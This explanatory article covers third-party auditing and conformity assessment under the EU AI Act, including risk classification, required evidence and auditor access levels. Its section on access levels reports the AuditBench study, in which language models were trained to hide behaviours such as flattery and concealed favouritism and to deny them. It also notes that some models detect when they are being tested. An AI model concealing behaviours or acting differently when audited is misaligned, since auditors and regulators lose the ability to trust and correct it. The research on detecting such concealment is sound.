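# Third-party auditing of AI systems and the EU's risk-based rules

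## Audits, conformity assessment and the origins of the EU's AI rules

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a handful of uses, leaves most systems almost untouched, and applies its heaviest requirements to a middle group called high-risk systems, which includes exam-scoring software, credit-scoring tools and the AI in surgical robots. A company that wants to sell a high-risk system in the EU must first show that it meets a set of legal requirements, a step called conformity assessment.

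A third-party audit is an examination against stated criteria by a body independent of both the system's maker and its user. The AI Act does not require one for every high-risk system. It lists eight areas of use as high-risk, and in seven of them the company that made the system assesses it, under *Article 43* as published by the European Commission. Outside assessors have a role in the eighth area, biometrics, and in assessing some AI built into products such as medical devices. Much therefore depends on how well companies check their own work and whether anyone reviews it later.

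### What an audit is

If a vendor builds software that reads CVs and scores job applicants, and a supermarket chain buys it to decide whom to interview, the AI Act calls the vendor the provider and the chain the deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system in a professional capacity. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI.

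Anyone who wants to audit this tool has to settle five things:

- **The object.** "The hiring tool" could mean one version of the scoring model, the whole product with the chain's own settings, or the vendor's procedures for building and testing it. A clean result for one of these is weak evidence about the others.
- **The criteria.** These are the rules that the object has to satisfy, fixed before the examination starts.
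- **The evidence.** The auditor might use test results, logs of past decisions, design documents or interviews with the engineers.
- **The judge.** Someone has to weigh the evidence against the criteria, and that person's independence from the people who want a good result affects how far others can trust the verdict.
- **The conclusion.** The judge states whether the object meets the criteria, and how far the finding reaches.

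Criteria are the easiest part of an audit to overlook. Suppose the auditor gives the tool 1,000 pairs of CVs, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, and the woman's CV scores lower in 560 pairs and the man's in 440. Names can shift scores for reasons unrelated to sex, but if sex had no effect, the woman's CV should score lower in about 500 pairs, with a standard deviation of about 16. An excess of 60 is almost certainly not due to chance. The tool fails if the criterion is "no detectable effect of sex", but passes on the same evidence if the criterion allows the woman's CV to score lower in up to 60% of pairs. Without a criterion, the auditor has done useful research but has no grounds for a verdict.

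Auditors usually classify audits by who does the judging. In a first-party audit, a vendor tests its own tool against the criteria. The vendor knows the system best and has full access to it, but it loses money if the result is bad. In a second-party audit, the customer, such as a supermarket chain buying a hiring tool, examines the tool before buying it or hires someone to do so. The chain wants to find defects, but mostly those that would hurt its own business. It will notice if the tool recommends people who quit after a week, but it may never notice the good applicants the tool wrongly rejected. In a third-party audit, a body with no stake in the sale examines the tool. Rejected applicants have the most to lose from a biased score but are neither maker nor customer, and a third-party audit is the only kind in which the auditor is supposed to have no reason to favour the companies over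 them. Whether that holds when the vendor pays the auditor is a separate question.

The EU's legal term, "conformity assessment", is broader than "audit". *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2008 regulation, which defines it as demonstrating whether a product, process, service, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. The definition does not specify who must do this, so a vendor's own assessment is as valid in law as an outside laboratory's, provided the law allows self-assessment for its product. The vendor of the hiring tool must assess the tool itself, because employment is one of the seven areas in which the AI Act requires "internal control", its name for conformity assessment by the provider. The vendor can still pay for an outside audit, but that audit would have no place in the legal procedure.

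### The product-safety model behind the AI Act

In the AI Act, the EU reused its long-standing system for checking products. This system, the New Legislative Framework, consists of two laws from 2008 and one from 2019 that set common rules for selling products across the EU. Recital 9 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) calls for AI rules consistent with all three. BSI's *Updated guidance on implementation of EU product rules* lists nine elements in the framework, including the control of goods from third countries. At its core is a sequence of steps already familiar to toy manufacturers.

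Legislators first write essential requirements, which state what a product must achieve but not how to engineer it. For high-risk AI, these requirements address problems such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. The hiring tool, for instance, will need an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the Act does not define numerically.

Experts in the European standards organisations supply the detail that the rules leave out. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, made at the Commission's request, whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, which is called the presumption of conformity. Following a standard is voluntary, as the European Parliament (2025) noted in a resolution that praised the framework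 for making product law more consistent. A provider that doesn't follow one has to show for itself that its system meets the requirements.

The next step is conformity assessment. One of the 2008 laws sets out eight procedures, called modules and lettered A to H, and legislators choose from these when they write the rules for a type of product. The modules differ mainly in how much the manufacturer may do alone and how much it must leave to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out third-party conformity assessment. Notified bodies are often private firms. Jacobs and colleagues explain that each country has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that assesses and monitors the notified bodies.

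After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration that the system meets the requirements. Under *Article 47* of the AI Act, the provider assumes responsibility for compliance by drawing up the declaration, must keep it up to date, and must keep it available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. The provider also applies the CE mark, which is also found on chargers and toys. Manufacturers apply the mark themselves, so it does not signify official approval.

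Public authorities mostly become involved after that. Market surveillance authorities check products already on sale and can order a company to correct or withdraw them. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has authorised it, whereas the vendor of the hiring tool needs nobody's permission. It can correctly complete every step before sale without any official or other outsider looking at the software.

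*Recital 125*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, gives the official reason for leaving so much to the provider, though the reasoning is odd. It first says that an adequate procedure involving notified bodies is important because these systems are complex and risky. It then limits that procedure for AI outside products, "at least in an initial phase", because of the current experience of professional certifiers in product safety and the different nature of the risks. This argument rests on a shortage of suitable auditors and would no longer hold if the shortage ended. It gives no reason to think that providers judge their own systems well. The legislators seem to have recognised this, since they gave the Commission the power to extend outside assessment to the other seven areas once notified bodies have the capacity.

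For AI inside products, the provider follows the assessment procedure set by the law on that product, which spares manufacturers from having one device assessed twice. But under the Act, AI in a product counts as high-risk only if that same law requires a third-party assessment, and Jacobs and colleagues argue that this classification takes too little account of risks specific to AI. All four work for Germany's national accreditation body, though they write in their own names. They know the procedures from the inside, but their employer supervises outside assessors, so a reader might expect them to favour more third-party assessment. Their objection still looks sound, because the classification depends on rules that legislators wrote with physical hazards in mind.

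The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU regulation that amended the AI Act, makes clear in its recitals that putting a high-risk AI system in a product does not automatically require assessment by a notified body. Even where the product's law calls for a third party, the manufacturer can still rely on harmonised standards instead if that law allows it.

### From ethics guidelines to binding law

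The EU's AI rules began as voluntary guidelines. In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission had convened, published its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. They set out seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, data governance and transparency. Those four have since become legal requirements for high-risk systems. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha points out that regulators around the world have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules.

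The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI moved the discussion towards legislation. It warned that AI inside regulated products could face duplicate checks, and proposed making the new assessments part of existing ones. The Commission built its 2021 draft law on the New Legislative Framework, which made this possible. The draft distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risks. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the Parliament then made several changes, including adding a chapter on general-purpose models. These models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many different tasks and be built into many different systems, so they fit awkwardly into a scheme that classifies systems by use.

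The negotiation took about three years. European Sources Online records that the Council settled its position on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament on 14 June 2023, and that the two reached an informal deal in December 2023. Both institutions endorsed the text in spring 2024, signed it on 13 June and published it on 12 July. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of the high-risk rules were due to apply two years later.

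The standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were all late. The European Union gave these delays as its reason for passing the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the high-risk rules, added two bans and changed a number of other provisions. The presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for the high-risk rules.

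The product-safety model may change too. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported in June that the Commission planned to review the New Legislative Framework together with the EU's laws on standardisation and market surveillance, under the heading of a "European product act". Any new assessment modules would affect manufacturers only after being added to the separate laws on products such as toys and lifts.

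### When the rules apply

The dates below come from the amendment as published in the Official Journal. For provisions it didn't change, they come from *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial copy of the amended article. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* matches these dates. Annex III of the Act lists the eight high-risk areas of use, and Annex I lists product laws.

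| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the duty to promote AI literacy among staff, and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies, duties of providers of general-purpose models, governance bodies, and penalties (except fines on providers of general-purpose models) |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything without a date of its own, including most transparency duties and fines on providers of general-purpose models |
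| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems, such as the hiring tool |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I |

The amendment postponed the Annex III date by sixteen months and the product date by twelve, so as of December 2026 the vendor of the hiring tool has no duty under the Act to assess it. The amendment did not postpone the section of the Act that contains the articles on conformity assessment, so those articles have formally applied since August 2026. However, the requirements that a system would be assessed against do not apply until the later dates.

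If a vendor lawfully sells the first copy of a system before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules do not apply to that model unless the vendor later makes significant changes to its design. Under the recitals, a single unit is enough, and further copies of the same type and model may go on sale later with no additional obligations or certification as long as the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a tool built for a state employment office has a deadline, while one built for supermarkets may never have one. How much this exempts in practice will depend on what counts as a significant change, a question that arises with each update because vendors of hiring software retrain and update it all the time.

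## How the AI Act sorts systems by risk

A provider has to classify its system before selling it, because the class determines which duties apply and whether anyone has to assess the system. Under the AI Act, the provider classifies the system by working through a sequence of legal questions, mostly about what the system is for, rather than by applying a scoring formula.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the most detailed guide to the sequence. The Commission published it on 19 May, more than three months after the Act's deadline. A spokesperson said the Commission needed time to take in stakeholder feedback, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission plans to adopt a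 final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* by Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The May draft also predates the July amendment, so some of its passages on products are out of date.

### Is it AI, and is it banned?

The provider first determines whether its software counts as an AI system. The Act's definition covers a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A system can meet this definition even if it doesn't learn after release. A program that works out from past sales how customers respond to prices is covered, but a shop's script that always sets the price 1% below the cheapest rival's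 probably isn't, because it follows a rule that a person wrote. The Act also excludes systems that serve only military, defence, national security or scientific research purposes.

If the software is AI, the provider checks it against Article 5, which bans ten practices. Eight date from the original Act. They cover AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions, exploits vulnerabilities such as age or poverty, scores people's social behaviour in ways that cause them unjustified or unrelated disadvantages, or predicts crimes from a personality profile alone. They also cover scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases, inferring emotions at work or in education (except for medical or safety reasons), and deducing traits such as race or sexual orientation from biometric data. The eighth bans police from using live biometrics to identify people in public places,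 with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing persons.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI added the other two bans, which cover child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images of identifiable people who have not consented. A deployer breaks them only by using a system to make such material. A provider breaks them by selling a system meant to make it, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly generates it and lacks adequate safeguards. One image generator can therefore be banned while another with the same purpose and abilities is allowed because it has working filters. This is unusual, since a system's intended purpose decides most of the other steps.

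A system that falls under an exception to a ban is usually classed as high-risk, as with emotion recognition used at work for medical or safety reasons.

### AI in products

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product regulated by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment for the product. The laws in Annex I cover toys, lifts, medical devices, radio equipment, cars and aircraft, among other products.

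A component qualifies as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, as with a system that monitors gas concentrations and orders a shutdown. It also qualifies if its failure could endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. The European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Its purpose is to save fuel, but it is a safety component if a fault could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. AI that learns a family's habits and adjusts the heating schedule is not a safety component if the worst outcome of a fault is a cold house or a bigger bill.

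The 2026 amendment narrowed this concept, because legislators thought the old definition was unclear and risked pulling in too many systems. It now defines a safety function by purpose: the component must be there to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. Three new paragraphs in Article 6 add detail:

- **Article 6(1a)** excludes AI whose only use is in non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
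- **Article 6(1b)** brings such AI back in if its failure would endanger health and safety.
- **Article 6(1c)** concerns the second condition. If a product needs a third-party assessment only because of other risks, such as radio interference that does not affect health or safety, that assessment no longer counts.

Much of this matches how the Commission had already read the old definition in its May draft, so the change is smaller than it looks. It does narrow the rules in one respect, because the definition covers failures that endanger property, while Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. Suppose an AI component tunes a boiler for fuel economy, and a fault could wreck the boiler without hurting anyone. The definition on its own would make this a safety component, but Article 6(1a) arguably excludes it, and Article 6(1b) does not bring it back. A court might read the provisions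 differently.

The Commission interprets the condition about third-party assessment to cover AI in a product even if the manufacturer may rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body, because the manufacturer's choice of procedure does not change the risk class. Under this reading, a toy maker can lawfully sell a high-risk system without any outside assessment.

The amendment moved the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, to avoid overlaps between the two laws. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly to products under Section A. For products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, legislators or the Commission have to write equivalent requirements into the product's own law. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows how little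 of the Act applies to Section B products. The provisions that do apply are mainly the classification rule, a new article on real-world testing, and a block of closing articles, most of which amend other laws.

An AI vision system that stops a factory robot when a person steps too close can still be high-risk, but the AI requirements for it will be in the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add them there, at a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's, so that they apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission misses that date, the system could be classified as high-risk but subject to few AI-specific requirements.

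### The eight areas of use

The second way a system can be classed as high-risk is through Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, the annex lists specific uses, and only those uses qualify.

A system's purpose is the one the provider states in its instructions, advertising, sales materials and technical documentation. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the list, because it does not change the system's purpose. Splitting the system into harmless-looking modules does not either, because the Commission would treat modules that jointly influence a decision as one system.

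General-purpose products such as chatbots are harder to classify. The European Commission would treat an assistant as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for practically anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. Even if the provider excludes them properly, a customer can still adapt the assistant for a high-risk use. A supermarket chain that turns a general assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties.

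A system on the list can still avoid the high-risk class through Article 6(3), which exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm. The provider must show that the system does at least one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade the child is applying for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by flagging errors in a completed report.
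- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human judgement unless a person properly reviews the matter. A tool that spots inconsistencies in a teacher's grading would qualify.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by finding the legal provisions relevant to a claim for benefits.

The stated reason for the exemption is low risk, but providers do not have to measure risk to use it. In the European Commission's reading, a system that meets any one of the four conditions qualifies, even if "certain risks might remain". The Commission compensates by reading the conditions narrowly. For example, a tool that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" fails the first condition because it makes a value judgement.

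Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, health, reliability or economic situation. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but using those facts to predict their behaviour is. A system that evaluates a person can influence the decision about them even if its provider calls the task preparatory, so legislators gave providers no discretion here.

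The profiled person can be someone other than the job or loan applicant. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's recruitment decisions could meet the third condition, but the exemption does not apply because the tool also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

A provider that relies on the exemption must record its reasoning before the sale, including why the system does not profile, and give the record to the authorities on request. It must also register the system in a public EU database. The 2026 amendment kept this registration duty but removed two items from the form, including a short summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk. The provider must still name the condition it relies on, so a journalist or rejected applicant can learn that the provider claims its system performs a "preparatory task", but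 not how it justifies the claim.

### Transparency duties and general-purpose models

Providers and deployers of a system that is neither banned nor high-risk may still have duties under Article 50. Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, and providers of generative systems must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them.

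Systems in this class, which writers on the Act often misleadingly call "limited-risk", can also be high-risk. A hiring tool that interviews applicants by chat, for example, has both sets of duties. For software outside all these categories, such as a spam filter, the provider and deployer need only support AI literacy among their staff. Since the 2026 amendment, they do not have to guarantee any specific level of it.

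The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use to classify. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, it regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. All providers of these models have some duties, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" have more.

A model belongs to the systemic-risk group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models puts the total at six operations per parameter per token of training text, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and a token is a word or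 part of one. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is well above it.

A model's class does not determine the risk class of a system built on it. For example, a CV screener is high-risk whether it runs on a large model or a small one.

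### Four systems put through the procedure

| System | Banned? | Product needing third-party assessment? | Use in Annex III? | Exempt? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV screener | No | No | Yes, employment | No, it profiles applicants | High-risk, rules apply from 2 December 2027 |
| MRI-analysis tool | No | Yes, medical device | Makes no difference | Exemption unavailable for products | High-risk, rules apply from 2 August 2028 |
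| Life-insurance pricing | No | No | Yes, essential services | No, it profiles customers | High-risk, rules apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Retail or airline pricing | Normally not | No | No | Not needed | Not high-risk |

The CV screener is the easiest case to classify. The European Commission's draft describes nearly the same product, which compares CVs with a job description, scores them and produces a "top 5" list that recruiters may override. It is high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to the decision. If the vendor reduced it to converting file formats and sorting degrees into standard categories, it could qualify for the exemption. Adding a module that infers applicants' emotions from video would risk breaking the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace, because the Commission interprets "workplace" broadly.

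The MRI tool looks for tumours in scans. Software that supplies information for diagnosis is a medical device under EU law, and generally falls into a class that requires assessment by a notified body. The tool is therefore a regulated product in its own right, so the debate over safety components does not affect it. Software that only books appointments for the scanner is not a medical device, so this rule would not make it high-risk.

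Life-insurance pricing falls under point 5 of Annex III, which covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. The software typically uses applicants' age, health, family history and habits to estimate the chance that they will die in a given period, which is profiling. The Commission also includes private long-term care insurance and some personal pension products, but excludes tools that help design a new policy or handle claims. An insurer that builds the software for its own use under its own name is both provider and deployer, so the company that profits from the price also classifies and assesses the system.

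**Dynamic pricing** means adjusting prices continually in response to demand, stock or rivals' prices. An airline's system that learns from bookings is AI, but it is not high-risk, because it is not part of a regulated product and Annex III does not list it. Profiling passengers would not change this, since profiling only cancels an exemption for uses already on the list. A seller that exploited poor or elderly customers seriously enough could break one of the bans, but ordinary price-setting falls far short of that. If such software keeps prices high across a whole market, competition law might apply.

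### Do the categories track risk?

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but a provider that looks up a use in Annex III estimates neither. A CV screener that a bakery uses on 20 applicants a year is in the same class as one that filters two million. Software that prices life insurance is high-risk, while software that prices car insurance is not, even though the law requires drivers to insure their cars. The legal scholar Martin Ebers argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the Act relies on closed, predefined categories with too little empirical evidence and no proper weighing of risks against benefits. Jacobs and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI in products.

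The main argument for fixed lists is legal certainty. A hiring tool's harm depends heavily on how customers use it, which the vendor cannot observe before the first sale. If the tool's risk class depended on measured harm, the vendor would learn its duties too late to design for them, whereas with a list it can know them before writing any code. The Commission also defends the list as proportionate, because most AI systems fall outside it, even within the eight areas.

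Defenders can add that the Act does require the Commission to assess risk, but for whole categories of use rather than single systems. The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses by delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Before adding a use, it must weigh eleven factors, including how widely such systems are used, whether they have already done harm, and how easily people can avoid or reverse the outcome.

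The Commission can add to the list of high-risk uses only within the eight existing areas, and only if the new use threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as uses already listed. It could perhaps add software that sets household electricity prices, under essential private services, but airline pricing would probably need a new law. The categories work reasonably well for systems that can seriously harm an identifiable person, such as a rejected applicant, but badly for systems that cost millions of people a few euros each.

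Estimates of how many systems are high-risk are old and rough. The Commission assumed 5% to 15% when it estimated the costs of its 2021 proposal. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, classified 106 systems from business functions such as marketing and human resources. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, and it could not settle the other 40%, so the share in its sample could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. The institute picked the systems itself and classified them before the Act's text was final, so its figures are weak evidence about the market today. The large unclear group matters more, because the provider makes the first decision in such cases and saves money if it decides that a system is not high-risk.

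The safeguards against self-serving classification have a gap. A provider that accepts that its system is on the Annex III list but claims the exemption must record its reasons and register. A provider that decides its system is not on the list at all has to do neither, so the more evasive answer leaves less of a record. Authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules, but they first have to find out that the system exists.

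## What a system needs before anyone can audit it

A system is auditable with respect to a claim if an outsider can get enough evidence to confirm or refute that claim, so the same product can be auditable for one claim and not for another. For example, a researcher can test whether a hiring tool shortlists men and women at similar rates by sending it CVs. Test CVs can't settle whether the developer removed mislabelled CVs from the training data. The researcher can check that only if someone kept records and lets the researcher read them.

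*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency (information about a system is available) and explainability (people can understand how it reaches its outputs). Both help an auditor, but neither is strictly necessary. Even if nobody can explain a neural network's scores, an auditor who can run it on enough applicants can still measure whom it selects.

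### The evidence the AI Act makes providers produce

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set the requirements for high-risk systems, and each provides material an auditor can use. The table follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy.

| Article | What the provider must produce | Question it helps an auditor answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | A record of foreseeable risks, the measures against them, and tests against criteria set beforehand | Did the provider foresee this harm and act on it? |
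| 10, data governance | Records of where the data came from, how staff labelled and cleaned it, its gaps and its possible biases | Does the data resemble the people the system will judge? |
| 11 and Annex IV, technical documentation | The version, design choices, test reports, accuracy for specific groups, and later changes | Which system did the provider test, and do the results support its conclusion? |
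| 12, logs | Automatic records of events while the system runs | What did the system do in a particular case? |
| 13, instructions for use | The purpose, expected accuracy, known limitations and guidance on reading the output | What did the provider promise its customers, and what did it warn them about? |
| 14, human oversight | Tools and measures that let people understand, override and stop the system | Could a recruiter realistically have overruled the score? |
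| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | An appropriate level of each, with accuracy declared in the instructions | Does the system perform as declared, even with faulty inputs or under attack? |

Suppose women complain that a hiring tool marks down anyone who has taken a career break. The auditor can check the risk file to see whether the vendor considered career breaks, and the data records for how many past applicants had one. The design documents should state what the vendor trained the model to optimise. If the vendor trained it to favour applicants who resembled the client's past hires, the auditor has a likely cause. Test reports must carry a date and a signature, so the auditor can tell whether the vendor looked for the problem before the sale or only after the complaint.

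Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company under audit. Article 9 requires a provider to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined in advance, so the provider cannot choose its pass mark after seeing the results. But the provider picks those thresholds, and in practice it also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Small and mid-sized companies can submit simplified technical documentation, so an auditor may have less to start from.

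The logs also have weaknesses. The Act sets minimum contents, such as the start and end time of each use, for the logs of systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. A hiring tool only has to be able to record events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring its operation. Companies must keep logs for at least six months, compared with ten years for technical documentation, so the record of an applicant's case may be gone if they complain after a year.

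How much a log proves also depends on who could have altered it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence from 0 to 3. A system's own account of what it did gets 0. Logs that the provider controls get 1, because the system cannot tamper with them but the provider can. A record gets 2 if an outside witness holds a digital fingerprint that would expose later changes, and 3 if secure hardware also guards against fabrication when the record is created. Articles 12 and 19 of the AI Act do not require tamper-proofing, so ordinary logs kept under the Act would get 1.

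Ghanem and Al-Bander also warn that a genuine record may cover only part of what happened. If a hiring tool logs the applicants it scored but not those an earlier filter removed, nobody can calculate true selection rates from the log, however secure it is.

Few outsiders will see most of this material. The technical documentation is for authorities and notified bodies, and authorities can request the logs. However, the vendor of a hiring tool must publish its instructions for use in the public EU database, including the tool's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. A journalist who finds "90% accurate" there at least has a specific claim to test.

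### What each level of access can establish

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of access. Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access adds the model's parameters (weights) and intermediate calculations. Outside-the-box access covers code, documents, data and the company's test results.

An auditor can check many claims about a system's behaviour by querying it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least query access. The evidence comes directly from the system, and the same test works whatever model the vendor uses. Cen and Alur concede that queries cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

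Queries can also miss rare failures. If 3,000 test CVs produce no failure, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A tool that screens two million people could still fail about 2,000 times. Some large models can also detect that they are being tested.

Access to the weights should help with some of this. An auditor could confirm that the model has no input for sex, which no finite set of queries can prove. The model could still use a proxy, such as membership of a women's football team. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than query access.

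The best experimental evidence favours white-box access less than one might expect. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and then trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, submitting ten guesses about the hidden behaviour each time. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best query-based tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

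Tools that read or altered the model's internals did worse. They helped with some models, mainly those that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions and had received the weaker training against confessing. For those models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. The tools made almost no difference with models that had learned from example conversations.

These results come from one investigator running on a fairly small model with the tools of early 2026, so they don't show that access to weights is useless. To use the winning tool, an auditor must be able to send the model raw text, which a public chat window doesn't allow. Even the best setup missed the hidden behaviour in 42% of runs when allowed ten guesses, so a clean result from such an audit is fairly weak evidence that nothing is hidden.

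*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) also points out that auditors can have access to a system without having usable evidence. A table of a million internal values is useful to an audit only when someone can connect them to the claim and another person can check the connection.

Auditors can learn how the company works from its documents, data and staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes internal test results, system logs and structured interviews with staff among the forms of access an auditor might need. Interviews matter because staff may not follow the written procedures. For example, an engineer might mention that the team skipped the bias review for the last three releases. But none of this establishes how the system behaves, since a company can follow an excellent procedure and still release a biased tool.

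The evidence an auditor needs may be split between companies. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the position of a business that deploys someone else's model. For example, a supermarket chain that buys a hiring tool has the logs, settings and final decisions, while the vendor has the weights and training data. Outside researchers, who have the least stake in a favourable result, often have neither. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), they often rely on querying the system, while internal teams may have full access.

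The AI Act gives notified bodies broad access, but they can get access to the model's parameters only after documents, data and further tests have proved insufficient.

### Suppliers' models and sensitive data: two changes in 2026

Many vendors build hiring tools on general-purpose models from other companies. These vendors may be unable to tell an auditor what the underlying model was trained on or how it fails. Article 25 of the EU's AI Act addresses this problem, and a 2026 amendment made the article more specific.

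Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The amendment added AI models to the list of supplies. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Act sets no minimum contents for the agreement, and a ten-person vendor will have little bargaining power against a large model company.

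Article 25(2) covers companies that become providers by changing someone else's product, like the supermarket chain that adapts a general assistant to rank applicants. The original provider must cooperate with them. Since the amendment, this explicitly includes, where relevant, providing documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. The original provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The chain would then have all of a provider's duties but no right under Article 25(2) to the evidence it needs to fulfil them. Both paragraphs start to apply with the other high-risk rules.

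To check whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, someone has to know which applicants belong to that minority. EU data protection law restricts the use of such "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex is not a special category, so a vendor can compare men and women under the ordinary rules.

The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use these data, in exceptional cases, to detect and correct bias. Article 4a replaced that provision and extends the permission to deployers and to systems and models that are not high-risk. The European Union says it did this because deployers can also cause bias, and because bias can arise in systems outside the high-risk class. Article 4a already applies, so vendors can start testing before the high-risk rules take effect. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic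 or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.

Two of the safeguards make an outside audit harder. The company must not let "other parties" access the data, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Read literally, an independent auditor cannot receive the ethnicity data, and a later auditor cannot repeat the test. Article 4a leaves unclear whether a notified body, which has a right to see test data, counts as another party. The auditor could write the test, have the company run it, and receive only the totals, but would then have to trust that the company ran it honestly.

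### One hiring tool, several verdicts

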